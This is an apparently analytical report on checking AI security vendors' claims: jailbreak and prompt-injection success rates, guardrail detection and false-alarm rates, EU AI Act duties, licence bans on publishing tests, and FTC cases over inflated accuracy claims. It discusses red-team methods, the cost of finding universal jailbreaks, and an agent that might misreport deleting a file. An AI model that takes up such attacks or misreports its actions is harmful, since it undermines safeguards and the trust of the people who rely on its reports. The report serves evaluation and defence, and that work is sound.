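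Whether the Act treats a product as high-risk can depend on the customer. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that, under draft guidance from the European Commission, the main consideration for recruitment tools is how much they influence decisions. A tool may still be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. Testing a model in isolation cannot show how much it influences a customer's decisions.

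The Act's own check for high-risk systems is a conformity assessment, which compares the system and its documentation with the legal requirements before the system goes on the market. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the standalone systems the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment tools. Some biometric systems and many regulated products, such as medical devices, need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the duties those standards cover.

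These standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as those for recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. In October, Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) quoted legal consultant Andres Ojaver, who described the standards work as protracted and said member states were still setting up their supervisory authorities.

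A vendor that advertises a score for the high-risk duties today is therefore measuring itself against its own interpretation of rules that do not apply yet. Ten of the 15 entries in Mohan and colleagues' sample mapping cite such duties. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date may never have to meet them, because the Act generally covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date.

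Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans in Article 5 (since February 2025) and the duties for general-purpose models (since August 2025). Providers of new systems that generate text or images have had to mark their output in machine-readable form since August 2026, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Traceability, on which all 12 models in COMPL-AI scored zero, is this same marking duty, so a provider could now be fined for a failure that would not show in an overall score of 0.84.

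Only public authorities and courts can decide such cases. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office can now inspect premises, demand records and issue non-compliance decisions, which the EU's Court of Justice can review. National authorities handle other cases. In Germany, for example, the Federal Network Agency has the central role, and the financial regulator BaFin covers AI in regulated financial services.

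The situation is different for standards outside the Act. An accredited certification body can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how often attackers jailbreak its product. NIST's framework is voluntary and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so nobody can officially confirm a vendor's "NIST score".

### Using scores to find gaps

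These scores are best used to find gaps, and the people who build them often defend them on that basis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the documents in which 12 AI developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria that SaferAI, where the researchers work, derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

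The ranking is sensitive to the scoring method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another index, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they rated only written commitments, whereas other indexes also consider factors such as safety research. Changing the weights can also reverse the order, as with other composite scores. Doubling the weight of risk treatment, one of four equally weighted areas, would put Google DeepMind ahead by 21.8% to 21.0%.

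A written commitment is also weak evidence of what a company does. The paper notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document reporting test results), although its framework had led readers to expect one. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, and readers can check the scores themselves because it gives quotations and reasons for each one.

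The individual scores are much more useful than the totals. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. A developer can act on either finding even if the 18% figure is meaningless. Combining the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion gives a total of 54%, which means that competitors have already made many of the commitments a developer is missing.

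Mapping can also expose gaps in the standards themselves. Bhaladhare found that the original 2023 version of NIST's framework had no dedicated section on three of the ten language-model risks that OWASP lists: leaks of hidden instructions, attacks on the databases used for retrieval, and uncontrolled use of computing resources. A company could have scored 100% against that framework without checking for any of these three risks.

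A rough score is good enough for this purpose because its mistakes are usually quick to correct. If a grader wrongly reports that a company has no incident response plan, someone can produce the plan and correct the entry within an hour. But if the grader wrongly reports that a plan exists, nobody has a reason to look for it, so the company should have people check a sample of the high scores as well as all of the low ones.

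## Getting the records and access that a check needs

A reader can recompute Enkrypt AI's average from its four category scores, but properly testing whether Mohan and colleagues' 36.8% risk reduction is due to chance requires counts that the paper leaves out. The vendor has to supply such records, and some checks also need access to the product itself.

### Records that let an outsider recompute a figure

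| Record | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, guardrail and system prompt, with all settings, active safeguards and test dates | Whether the figure describes the product on sale |
| The requests and attacks, or a random sample that an outsider drew | Whether the requests are harmful, repeat one another or cover the buyer's threats |
| Every attempt in order, with the full prompt and raw output | Whether the rate counts attempts or goals, and whether another judge would score the answers the same way |
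| The judge's version, instructions, pass mark and verdicts, with any human labels | How far the judge's mistakes moved the rate |
| Excluded results and abandoned runs, with reasons | Whether the vendor dropped inconvenient results |
| The counts behind each percentage, and the code that combined them | Margins of error, other weightings and paired comparisons |

The last row matters even for academic work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

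A reader needs to know why a vendor excluded any attempts, because exclusions can be legitimate but also change the attack success rate. Huang and colleagues removed some empty answers, including ones that contained only an end-of-text marker, because their judge had counted them as successful attacks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, 750 fail and 200 time out. The attack success rate is 5% if the time-outs count as failures and 6.25% if the vendor removes them. The 5% figure is right if the product's own filter cut the connection, and the 6.25% figure is probably better if the testing software crashed.

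Abandoned runs are harder to spot. If a vendor tests a product five times, with 200 attacks each time, and the true attack success rate is 5%, the lowest of the five results will be about 3.2% on average. A vendor that publishes only that result can hand over a complete and accurate log of the run, and the log won't show that the other four took place.

The counts behind a percentage show how precise it is. One success in 50 attempts and 200 in 10,000 both give 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 10.6% for the first and from 1.7% to 2.3% for the second.

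### What each level of access can establish

Anyone can attack a product through its public interface, and one success that others can repeat refutes a claim that an attack never works. Public access is not enough to check a published rate, because an outsider usually can't see the exact version or the filters around it, and the vendor may change either during the test. The test may also break the vendor's rules. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that leading AI companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, including jailbreaking. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect researchers who act in good faith.

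With a test account, a buyer can choose the settings, connect its own documents and measure a rate that applies to its own use of the product. If the product is an agent that can take actions, the buyer also needs records from the tools the agent controls. HiddenLayer's *AI Discovery Product-Specific Terms* (2026) state that the company's automated attack tester assesses an agent from its text responses and cannot confirm that a prohibited action took place. An agent might report deleting a file that is still there, which would look like a successful attack, or it might delete a file without mentioning it.

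With the vendor's logs, an outsider can recompute the reported figure and score the answers again. Even a small sample can reveal scoring errors. If at least 5% of the verdicts are wrong, reading 59 randomly chosen entries gives at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The logs cannot prove that the vendor disclosed every run or tested the system it sells.

A reviewer working inside the vendor's own environment can confirm the version, rerun the original test and watch what the tools do, so this is the best place to reproduce a published figure. A test account may be better for finding out how the product will perform for a particular buyer, because the vendor's environment won't have that buyer's documents and permissions.

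### Reasons for secrecy, and partial remedies

Vendors have good reasons to keep some of this material private. Attackers could use a log of successful jailbreaks as instructions if the attacks still work. Logs from real use may contain customers' personal data, and detection rules and system prompts can be trade secrets. Tests also lose value once developers can train on them.

These reasons, including security, can justify withholding the text of prompts, answers and rules, but they hardly ever justify withholding the product version, the number of attempts, the number of exclusions or the judge's error rates.

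Before a test starts, a vendor can publish the test set's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so anyone who later receives the file can confirm that the vendor did not swap requests after seeing the results. An outsider can't judge the quality of the requests from the hash, so they should also read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If 20 of 100 sampled requests are harmless, the harmless share of the whole set is probably between 13% and 29%.

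On-site review suits customer data because the reviewer reads the logs on the vendor's computers and leaves with only counts and notes. The vendor still controls which logs the reviewer sees, and other people can't easily repeat the work, so the reviewer should publish a list of what the vendor refused to show.

Under third-party custody, an independent organisation keeps the test and runs it on every product. The vendor can't quietly discard a bad run, but it may see the prompts when they reach its servers. The custodian therefore needs either a promise that the vendor will not keep the prompts or a supply of fresh ones. The custodian also gains control over what the public learns. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to cite official results from its AILuminate benchmark but prohibit publishing unofficial ones. This prevents a vendor from advertising a favourable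 result from its own run as an AILuminate score, but it also prevents a critic from publishing an unfavourable one.

The simplest remedy is for the vendor to release its attacks after fixing the weaknesses, or a test set after replacing it. By then the product will probably have changed, and the attacks may still work on other companies' products. But old records can show whether the vendor reported its past figures honestly, which is useful evidence about its next figures.

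### Contracts that keep test results private

A buyer that runs its own test may not be free to publish the results. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) forbids customers to "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available any benchmark, performance or comparison tests" on its products, including tests run by the customer's contractors. The agreement generally limits either side's liability to $1 million or the price of the product, whichever is greater, but the limit does not apply to a customer who breaks this rule.

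HiddenLayer, which sells only AI security products, went further in one respect. Its *End User License Agreement* (2026), last updated in February, classifies the results of a customer's tests as HiddenLayer's confidential information. That could prevent the customer from sharing them privately with another buyer, as well as from publishing them. HiddenLayer's *Master Terms* (2026), dated June, have no such sentence, but they do have a general confidentiality clause about the company's technology. Lawyers could disagree about whether that clause covers a customer's own measurements, so a customer should check which document governs its order.

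AI developers use similar clauses. In *Benchmarking Non-Disclosure Restriction*, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes one for NIM, Nvidia's software for running AI models. Customers need Nvidia's written permission to disclose benchmark results, apart from exceptions that Nvidia lists separately. The practice is older than today's AI products. In comments to NIST on software supply chains, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison quoted such clauses from the licences of security tools. In 2009, they had been able to publish a comparison of two leading code-checking tools with a skilled analyst's work because the licences then allowed it.

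Careless customers do sometimes misconfigure a product and publish misleading results, and vendors can use this to argue for a ban on publishing. A right to see the results first and publish a reply would deal with the problem without a ban. A ban also biases what buyers can read. The *Master Terms* allow customer case studies if both sides agree, and HiddenLayer keeps final editorial control over them. Where a licence forbids publishing other results, the absence of bad customer tests is not evidence that the product did well.

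Under the same terms, an advertised figure may carry little legal weight. HiddenLayer promises that its products will substantially match their documentation, but the definition of documentation excludes marketing materials. The customer also agrees that it is not relying on any assurance outside the contract. However, the order form takes precedence over the general terms, so a customer buying because of a detection rate can ask for the rate and its test conditions to be included in the order form. It can also ask, preferably before it runs its own test, for the order form to include permission to publish the results.

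### Cases in which authorities examined performance claims

Authorities have challenged vendors' figures under laws against deceptive advertising. The three cases below involved an AI text detector, a weapons scanner and a tool that summarises medical records. The disputes were about what a figure meant and whether the vendor had evidence for it. The same questions apply to jailbreak rates and leakage scores, although none of the cases concerned either.

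Workado advertised that its detector could tell human writing from AI-generated text with over 98% accuracy. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing content. Tests showed about 53% accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text. A guardrail that does well on public prompts and badly on new ones has the same problem.

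The 53% figure does not quite show that the product "did no better than a coin toss", as the FTC official Chris Mufarrige said. The wording suggests that the figure covers only AI-generated text, which would make it a true-positive rate. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and rarely flagged human writing would be much better than a coin toss, so a buyer would also need the false-positive rate to judge the product.

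Workado settled, so no court ruled on either figure. The FTC's final order prohibited the company from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and required it to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably include information about training and testing.

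The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its AI-powered scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker used to stab a student. Officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. Customers face the same trade-off when they adjust a guardrail's threshold, so a detection rate measured at one setting and a false alarm rate measured at another do not together show how it would perform at any one setting.

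In a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC also called the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about accuracy, false alarms and the results of any testing. It defines competent and reliable evidence as work that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. Some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts, but schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days did not, perhaps because they had been able to test the scanners themselves. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and said that it could now "move forward without distraction", according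 to TipRanks' *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

Pieces Technologies' software summarises patient records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the model. Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, gives the same rate, written as less than one per 100,000, for "severe" hallucinations. Neither number means much until the company explains what counts as critical or severe, and whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or something else.

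If they are summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no such error to support the claim at 95% confidence. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for the check, but reviewing 300,000 by hand would be a huge job.

Texas's investigation concluded that Pieces' accuracy claims were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The agreement, announced in September 2024, imposed no fine. For five years, Pieces must either disclose what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its products' performance. It must also tell customers about known limitations. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately.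 It objected that the agreement does not mention its products' safety, and that the industry has no common scale for classifying such errors. The last point is fair, and is a good reason for vendors to publish their own definitions.

### What the EU AI Act requires providers to declare

In these American cases, the authorities acted after the companies had made their claims. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare performance from the start. Under Article 15, a system's instructions must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used. Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that have been tested and can be expected, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. These postponed duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

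The Act does not prescribe a jailbreak rate or any other security metric, so a provider could still choose whether to report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved. The supporting records will be better than what most buyers get today, because Annex IV requires technical documentation that covers the test data, procedures and metrics, along with dated and signed test reports and the test logs. But the provider has to show these records to the authorities, not to its customers.

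Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers to carry out and document adversarial testing of new general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The EU's AI Office can request the documentation, but the Act gives buyers no equivalent right.

A guardrail sold on its own usually falls outside the high-risk rules. But if another company builds it into a high-risk system, Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply. A recruitment software company could use that agreement to obtain the guardrail's version history, test counts and exclusions, and it can ask for them before December 2027.

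## Running an independent test

An independent test produces a new figure using attacks, settings and scoring rules that the vendor did not choose, while a review of the vendor's records checks the test that the vendor ran. Independent tests of guardrails are still rare. F5, which sells guardrails, concedes in *Setting the standard* (2026) that there are no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for judging whether AI security controls work.

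SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a useful template. The testing company wrote it in March to comply with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) standard, which requires testers to give public notice of a test, treat all products equally, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. The plan covers most of the steps below but leaves a few gaps.

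### Before the first attack

The tester should first write down the claim and the result that would count as a pass. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that a guardrail blocks at least 90% of the prompt injections hidden in documents. If it runs 200 independent attacks, the guardrail can miss at most 12. A guardrail that really blocks 95% would fail this test about one time in five. A company that finds this too harsh can plan more attacks, but it has to decide before it sees the results.

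The pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab that tests antivirus software and similar products, sets one for its business award. According to its *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), a product had to score at least 90% in each of two malware tests and raise no false alarms on business software and fewer than 50 on other clean software and websites. Fifteen of 16 products qualified.

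Next, the tester records the exact version of every product. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), which lists a test run by another lab, gives a version number for each of eight products, such as 26.6.2905a for Avast's business antivirus. Keeping a cloud guardrail at one version is harder because the vendor can update it without notice. The tester can run the same small set of attacks at the start, middle and end of the test, and treat a sudden change in the results as a sign that the product has changed.

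SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, adds no custom rules and discloses any exceptions. It also switches on every generally available protection that the test covers, which conflicts with using the default settings if a vendor leaves some of those protections off. Vendors can comment on the configuration before testing starts, so they have less reason to blame a bad installation afterwards. SecureIQLab then runs a few simple attacks to confirm that the product is intercepting traffic and writing logs. Without this check, an improperly connected product would look like one that blocks nothing.

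Thresholds are part of the configuration too. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DKnownAI Guard, made by their employer Beijing Caizhi Tech, with products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. They counted an input as blocked by Microsoft's harmful-content filter at any severity above zero, but as blocked by Lakera's product only if it reported a high-confidence detection. DKnownAI Guard caught 822 of 852 attacks and Lakera's product caught 812. With a lower threshold, Lakera's product might have caught the most, though probably with more false alarms.

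### Choosing attacks and harmless traffic

SecureIQLab's plan has 32 scenarios. Eight test what users send to the model, 13 test what the model sends back, three test the documents it retrieves, and eight contain only harmless requests. The plan doesn't cover standalone firewalls for AI agents, so a buyer of one needs a different test.

The harmless scenarios are the best part of the plan because several of them mirror an attack. In one scenario, an attacker sends enormous prompts to use up computing power. In its harmless counterpart, an employee asks for a summary of a long contract. A guardrail that blocks all long prompts would stop the attacker but also block the employee. Similarly, one scenario disguises attacks with other languages and encodings, and its harmless counterpart sends ordinary prompts in mixed scripts. Other harmless scenarios use malicious text quoted for analysis and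 security training materials that discuss jailbreaks.

Vendors should not see the attacks in advance. SecureIQLab publishes the aim of each scenario but not the prompts, and it isolates the products from one another so that what one learns from an attack cannot help another. MLCommons was less strict with version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which took its requests from a practice set intended for developers, so a developer could already have trained on them (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*).

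### Running the test and scoring it

Models and guardrails don't always respond the same way twice, so SecureIQLab repeats each test case. However, its plan doesn't state how many times, or how the results are combined. Suppose a product blocks each attack 80% of the time, and the tester tries each attack five times. The product passes on 33% of the attacks if a pass requires all five blocks, but on 94% if three are enough.

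Attackers that learn during the test can also make the comparison between products unfair. SecureIQLab (2026) uses AI agents that write and adapt attacks, and says that they learn from each engagement. Its head of engineering, Ahmed Garhy, argues that a fixed script is outdated before the results come out. That may be true, but if the agents improve as they go, the last product tested faces a better attacker than the first. A fairer test would run one fixed set of attacks on every product, then give an adaptive attacker the same starting knowledge and the same number of tries against each. The tester should report the two results separately.

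Scorers should not know which product they are looking at. This means removing product names and the wording of block messages, which can identify the vendor. They should settle which inputs are harmful before running any product, as did Li and colleagues, who relabeled 166 of 1,018 supposedly harmful inputs as harmless. With the original labels, DKnownAI Guard would still have come first, but by only 838 to 833.

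Vendors should then get a chance to challenge mistakes. SecureIQLab gives them two weeks to submit evidence, retests only after confirmed configuration errors, and applies any change in scoring to every product. These are good rules, but disputes tend to raise scores because vendors challenge only the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a product blocks 80 of 100 attacks, and the scorers wrongly record four blocks as misses and four misses as blocks. The errors cancel out, so the measured score is still 80. If the vendor then successfully disputes the four blocks recorded as misses, the score rises to 84. To avoid this, the tester should also recheck a random sample of the attacks recorded as blocked.

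SecureIQLab lets vendors apply to withdraw until the dispute phase ends, by which time they have seen their results. It accepts only three reasons: the product is out of scope, it is not generally available, or SecureIQLab decides that publication would not serve the public interest. The final report then lists the product as "Tested, not published". That is better than leaving it out, but readers can't tell whether the missing result was good or bad.

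### Publishing counts and an expiry date

A published result should include the counts, the exact configuration and a list of what the test left out. Counts let readers check the percentages. For example, NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) reports that a network security product blocked 311 of 317 exploits and gives the rate as 99.05%, but the correct figure is 98.1%.

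Another line in the report indicates which number is wrong. The product missed only low-severity exploits, and it blocked 98.26% of those. Three misses out of 172 would give that percentage, whereas six would require about 345 low-severity exploits, more than the whole test contained. The count should therefore almost certainly be 314, which does give 99.05%. A reader with only the headline percentage could not have found or corrected the mistake.

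Results also go out of date. SecureIQLab (2026) finished its cloud firewall test on 22 October 2025 and announced the comparative results on 19 March 2026, almost five months later. AI products can change much faster. The red-team study of Anthropic's models found that the attack success rate tripled between Claude Fable 5 and the minor update that followed it.

SecureIQLab's AI plan sets no expiry date. Goel and colleagues recommend a new evaluation whenever the model changes, the system moves to a different kind of use, or a new class of attack appears. A tester could combine these triggers with a fixed limit, such as six months, in case attackers improve while the product stays the same. Six months is a judgement call, and a shorter limit may suit a product with weekly updates.

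### How a weaker guardrail can score higher

For each threat, SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for blocking and logging it, 75% for blocking it without a useful log, 25% for logging it but letting it through, and 0% for neither. If every threat has the same weight, this comes to

score = 75 × share of threats blocked + 25 × share of threats logged

A product that blocks 90% of attacks and logs nothing scores 67.5. One that blocks 60% and logs everything scores 45 + 25 = 70, so it ranks higher even though it lets through four times as many attacks. Any product that logs everything outscores the first if it blocks at least 57% of attacks.

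There is a reasonable case for rewarding logs. In its announcement of the plan, SecureIQLab (2026) argues that a security team cannot investigate an attack it never hears about, or connect it with other suspicious activity. A bank with staff watching the logs around the clock might agree with the 25%. A small company where nobody reads the logs gets little from them and is probably better off with the product that blocks 90%.

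Neither buyer can learn what it needs from the total, because a score of 70 could mean a 60% block rate with complete logs, a 93% block rate with no logs, or anything in between. SecureIQLab also weights its results by risk and relevance to businesses, but the weights are not in the plan. The plan's scoring table also doesn't show how to grade the harmless scenarios, where the right response is to let the request through.

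AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the organisation's listing of the test, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. More than four months after that date, web and news searches have found no published results. The delay is not evidence that the products did badly, but without results the test cannot yet help buyers choose a guardrail.

### Prompt injection in the web-protection test

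SecureIQLab has published results from a related test of 12 cloud products that protect websites and APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The test included attacks on language models for the first time. SecureIQLab reports that nine of the 12 products scored 100% for blocking prompt injection and that the lowest score was 35%.

The test clearly separates the worst product from the rest, but it can't rank the nine at the top. Harder attacks might separate them. The 35% also isn't reflected in the product's headline score, because SecureIQLab leaves the language model results out of its "Complete Security Score". The average Complete Security Score rose from 74.51% in the previous edition to 86.80%, but the two editions covered different sets of vendors, so the rise does not show that any product improved.

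A score of zero can also be ambiguous. Six of the 12 products scored zero for protecting WebSocket connections, which keep a channel open between a browser and a server. At least one doesn't support WebSocket, while others support it but failed to stop the attacks. Buyers that don't use WebSocket can ignore these scores, but others would want to know which vendors claim a protection that doesn't work.

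The products differed even more in how they treated harmless traffic. Each received the same 1,452 ordinary web requests. Four products blocked none, the median product blocked nine, and the worst blocked 275 (18.9%). SecureIQLab scored harmless language model requests separately, using only 35 of them. A product that wrongly blocks 8% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of the 35.

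### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, and a guardrail detects 97% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, 100 are malicious and the guardrail flags 97 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

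97 / (97 + 9,999) ≈ 0.96%

or about one in 100. A guardrail that detected every attack would barely change this, raising the share to 0.99%. Reducing the false-positive rate has a much larger effect, as the table shows for the same million prompts. Two of the rates come from the web-protection test and are only for comparison, since web requests are not prompts.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
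|---|---|---|
| 18.9% (worst web-protection product) | about 189,000 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.96% |
| 0.62% (median web-protection product) | about 6,200 | 1.5% |
| 0.16% (advertised by Lakera) | about 1,600 | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

This problem doesn't show up in a test set, because a test set contains far more attacks than real traffic does. SecureIQLab sent each web-protection product 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. On that test, a product with 97% detection and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,560 real alarms and 15 false ones, a precision of 99%. The same product would have a precision of about 1% on traffic with one attack per 10,000 requests. SecureIQLab publishes a precision for each product, but buyers should recalculate it for their own traffic.

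A product that allowed all 1,452 harmless requests could still have a false-positive rate of 0.2%, or about 2,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. The requests must also resemble the buyer's traffic. DKnownAI Guard wrongly blocked 16 of its 166 harmless inputs, or almost 10%, but these inputs came from collections of harmful prompts and were unusually hard to judge. The rate on ordinary office questions would probably be much lower.

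How much false alarms matter depends on what the guardrail does when it flags a prompt. If it alerts a security team, the team will struggle to find the 97 real alerts among 10,000 false ones. If it blocks prompts automatically, nobody has to read the alerts, but 10,000 harmless requests go unanswered.

### Other ways to design the test

MLCommons measures how much worse a model does under attack. Its resilience gap is

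resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models got a lower safety grade under attack in version 0.5, with an average gap of 19.81 percentage points. For five models that also accept images, the gap was 25.27 points. In version 1.0 the overall gap was 7.6 points, but it tested eight models using different requests and attacks, so the smaller gap is not evidence of progress.

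The subtraction has a real advantage. Goel and colleagues used the same judge for both halves of the test. If the judge's error rates are also the same in both halves, its false positives cancel out:

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.04, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 17.2 points. The cancellation fails if jailbreaks change the style of the answers enough to change the judge's error rates, which is quite possible when an attack asks for role play or coded text.

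But the gap is a poor way to rank models. A model that falls from 99% safe answers to 91% under attack has a gap of eight points, while one that falls from 80% to 75% has a gap of only five, even though it is much less safe before and during the attack. Buyers should look at the score under attack first, then use the gap to see how many of the unsafe answers come from jailbreaks.

For each model, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal (reusable) jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to find one for Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

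A price is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage. Almost anyone could afford $58, while $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group. But the price covers only finding an attack, and once someone posts it online, others can use it for almost nothing. FAR.AI found that some components of its successful attacks were already on public forums. The headline prices are also for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The prices could also fall because automated attacks get cheaper to run, even if the models stay the same.

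NSS Labs (2026) takes a third approach. In April it released a method for testing guardrails in eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks, agents' use of tools, record-keeping and speed. It plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations without showing vendors all the test cases beforehand. NSS Labs matches the tests to the features each vendor documents publicly and does not aim to name a single winner.

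This avoids the WebSocket problem, since a product doesn't get a zero for something it never claimed to do. But two products' totals may then come from different tests, and a vendor could avoid a bad result by removing a weak feature from its documentation. A table that marks each feature as passed, failed or not supported would solve both problems. Searches have found no published results from this test or from SecureIQLab's AI plan.

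### Who pays, who chooses and who sells

SecureIQLab pays for its own tests but afterwards sells vendors reprints and badges, and under its AI plan vendors can buy the right to use the results in marketing. The company has no obvious reason to favour one vendor over another, but these sales give it a reason to design tests that produce results many vendors can advertise. There is no evidence that this has affected its scores, and it is evidently willing to publish poor results, since it reported a security score of 36.3% for one firewall.

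Vendors present the results in flattering terms. Palo Alto Networks, whose licence forbids customers to publish their own tests, promotes its firewall result with the line "Palo Alto Networks dominates testing" and describes itself as one of "only eight vendors" to pass the resiliency evaluation. SecureIQLab tested 12 vendors, so two thirds passed. Akamai's *Compare WAAP vendor efficacy data in this 2025 report* claims that Akamai beat its rival Cloudflare "by 40%" in another SecureIQLab test, which could mean 40 percentage points or a score 40% higher.

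The choice of products also matters. SecureIQLab considered 18 for its AI test, based on market presence, analysts' coverage and new ideas. The list omits AWS and Microsoft, although both sell widely available guardrails, so the top product in the test would not necessarily be the top product on the market. It includes HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks, whose permission SecureIQLab may need to publish results if it tests their products under their standard licences.

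Testers also have an interest in persuading people that they need tests. The EU AI Act lets most providers of standalone high-risk systems assess themselves, but SecureIQLab said in its March announcement that the Act's August 2026 deadline requires organisations to show that high-risk systems "have been independently evaluated". The EU has since postponed that deadline.

NSS Labs has closer ties to the industry. NSS Labs (2026) named Keysight, which makes network testing equipment, as lead partner for its guardrail programme. NSS Labs (2026) also wrote two white papers with AWS, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. One of the papers covers the questions buyers should ask when choosing a guardrail. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, quotes a Microsoft security architect who calls the guidance "vendor-agnostic". That may be fair, and vendors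 know a lot about how guardrails fail, but they are unlikely to suggest questions that would expose weaknesses in their own products.

MLCommons deals with the conflict differently. Employees of Google, Amazon and Nvidia helped develop version 0.5 of its benchmark, but the team tested only models with downloadable weights and did not name them. This kept companies from using the results to promote their models, but it also kept buyers from using them to choose a model.

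Comparisons run by a competitor deserve the most suspicion. GuardionAI's *Agent Security Benchmark*, an undated page, describes its comparisons as independent and ranks GuardionAI's own guardrail first, with an F1 score of 86.33%, and Amazon's last, with 10.83%. In the test by Li and colleagues, whose company also ranked its own product first, Amazon's guardrail caught 87.2% of attacks. F1 and detection rate are different measures, but an 87.2% detection rate in GuardionAI's test would produce an F1 that low only if about 94% of the guardrail's alarms were false. More likely, the two companies used very different attacks or settings.

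Replacing these companies with a neutral lab would remove the incentive to favour one product, but the lab would still have to choose the attacks, the thresholds and how much credit to give for a log entry. Even honest choices can change the ranking as much as biased ones. For example, a lab that counted only blocked attacks would rank the 90% product above the 60% one, while SecureIQLab would rank it below.

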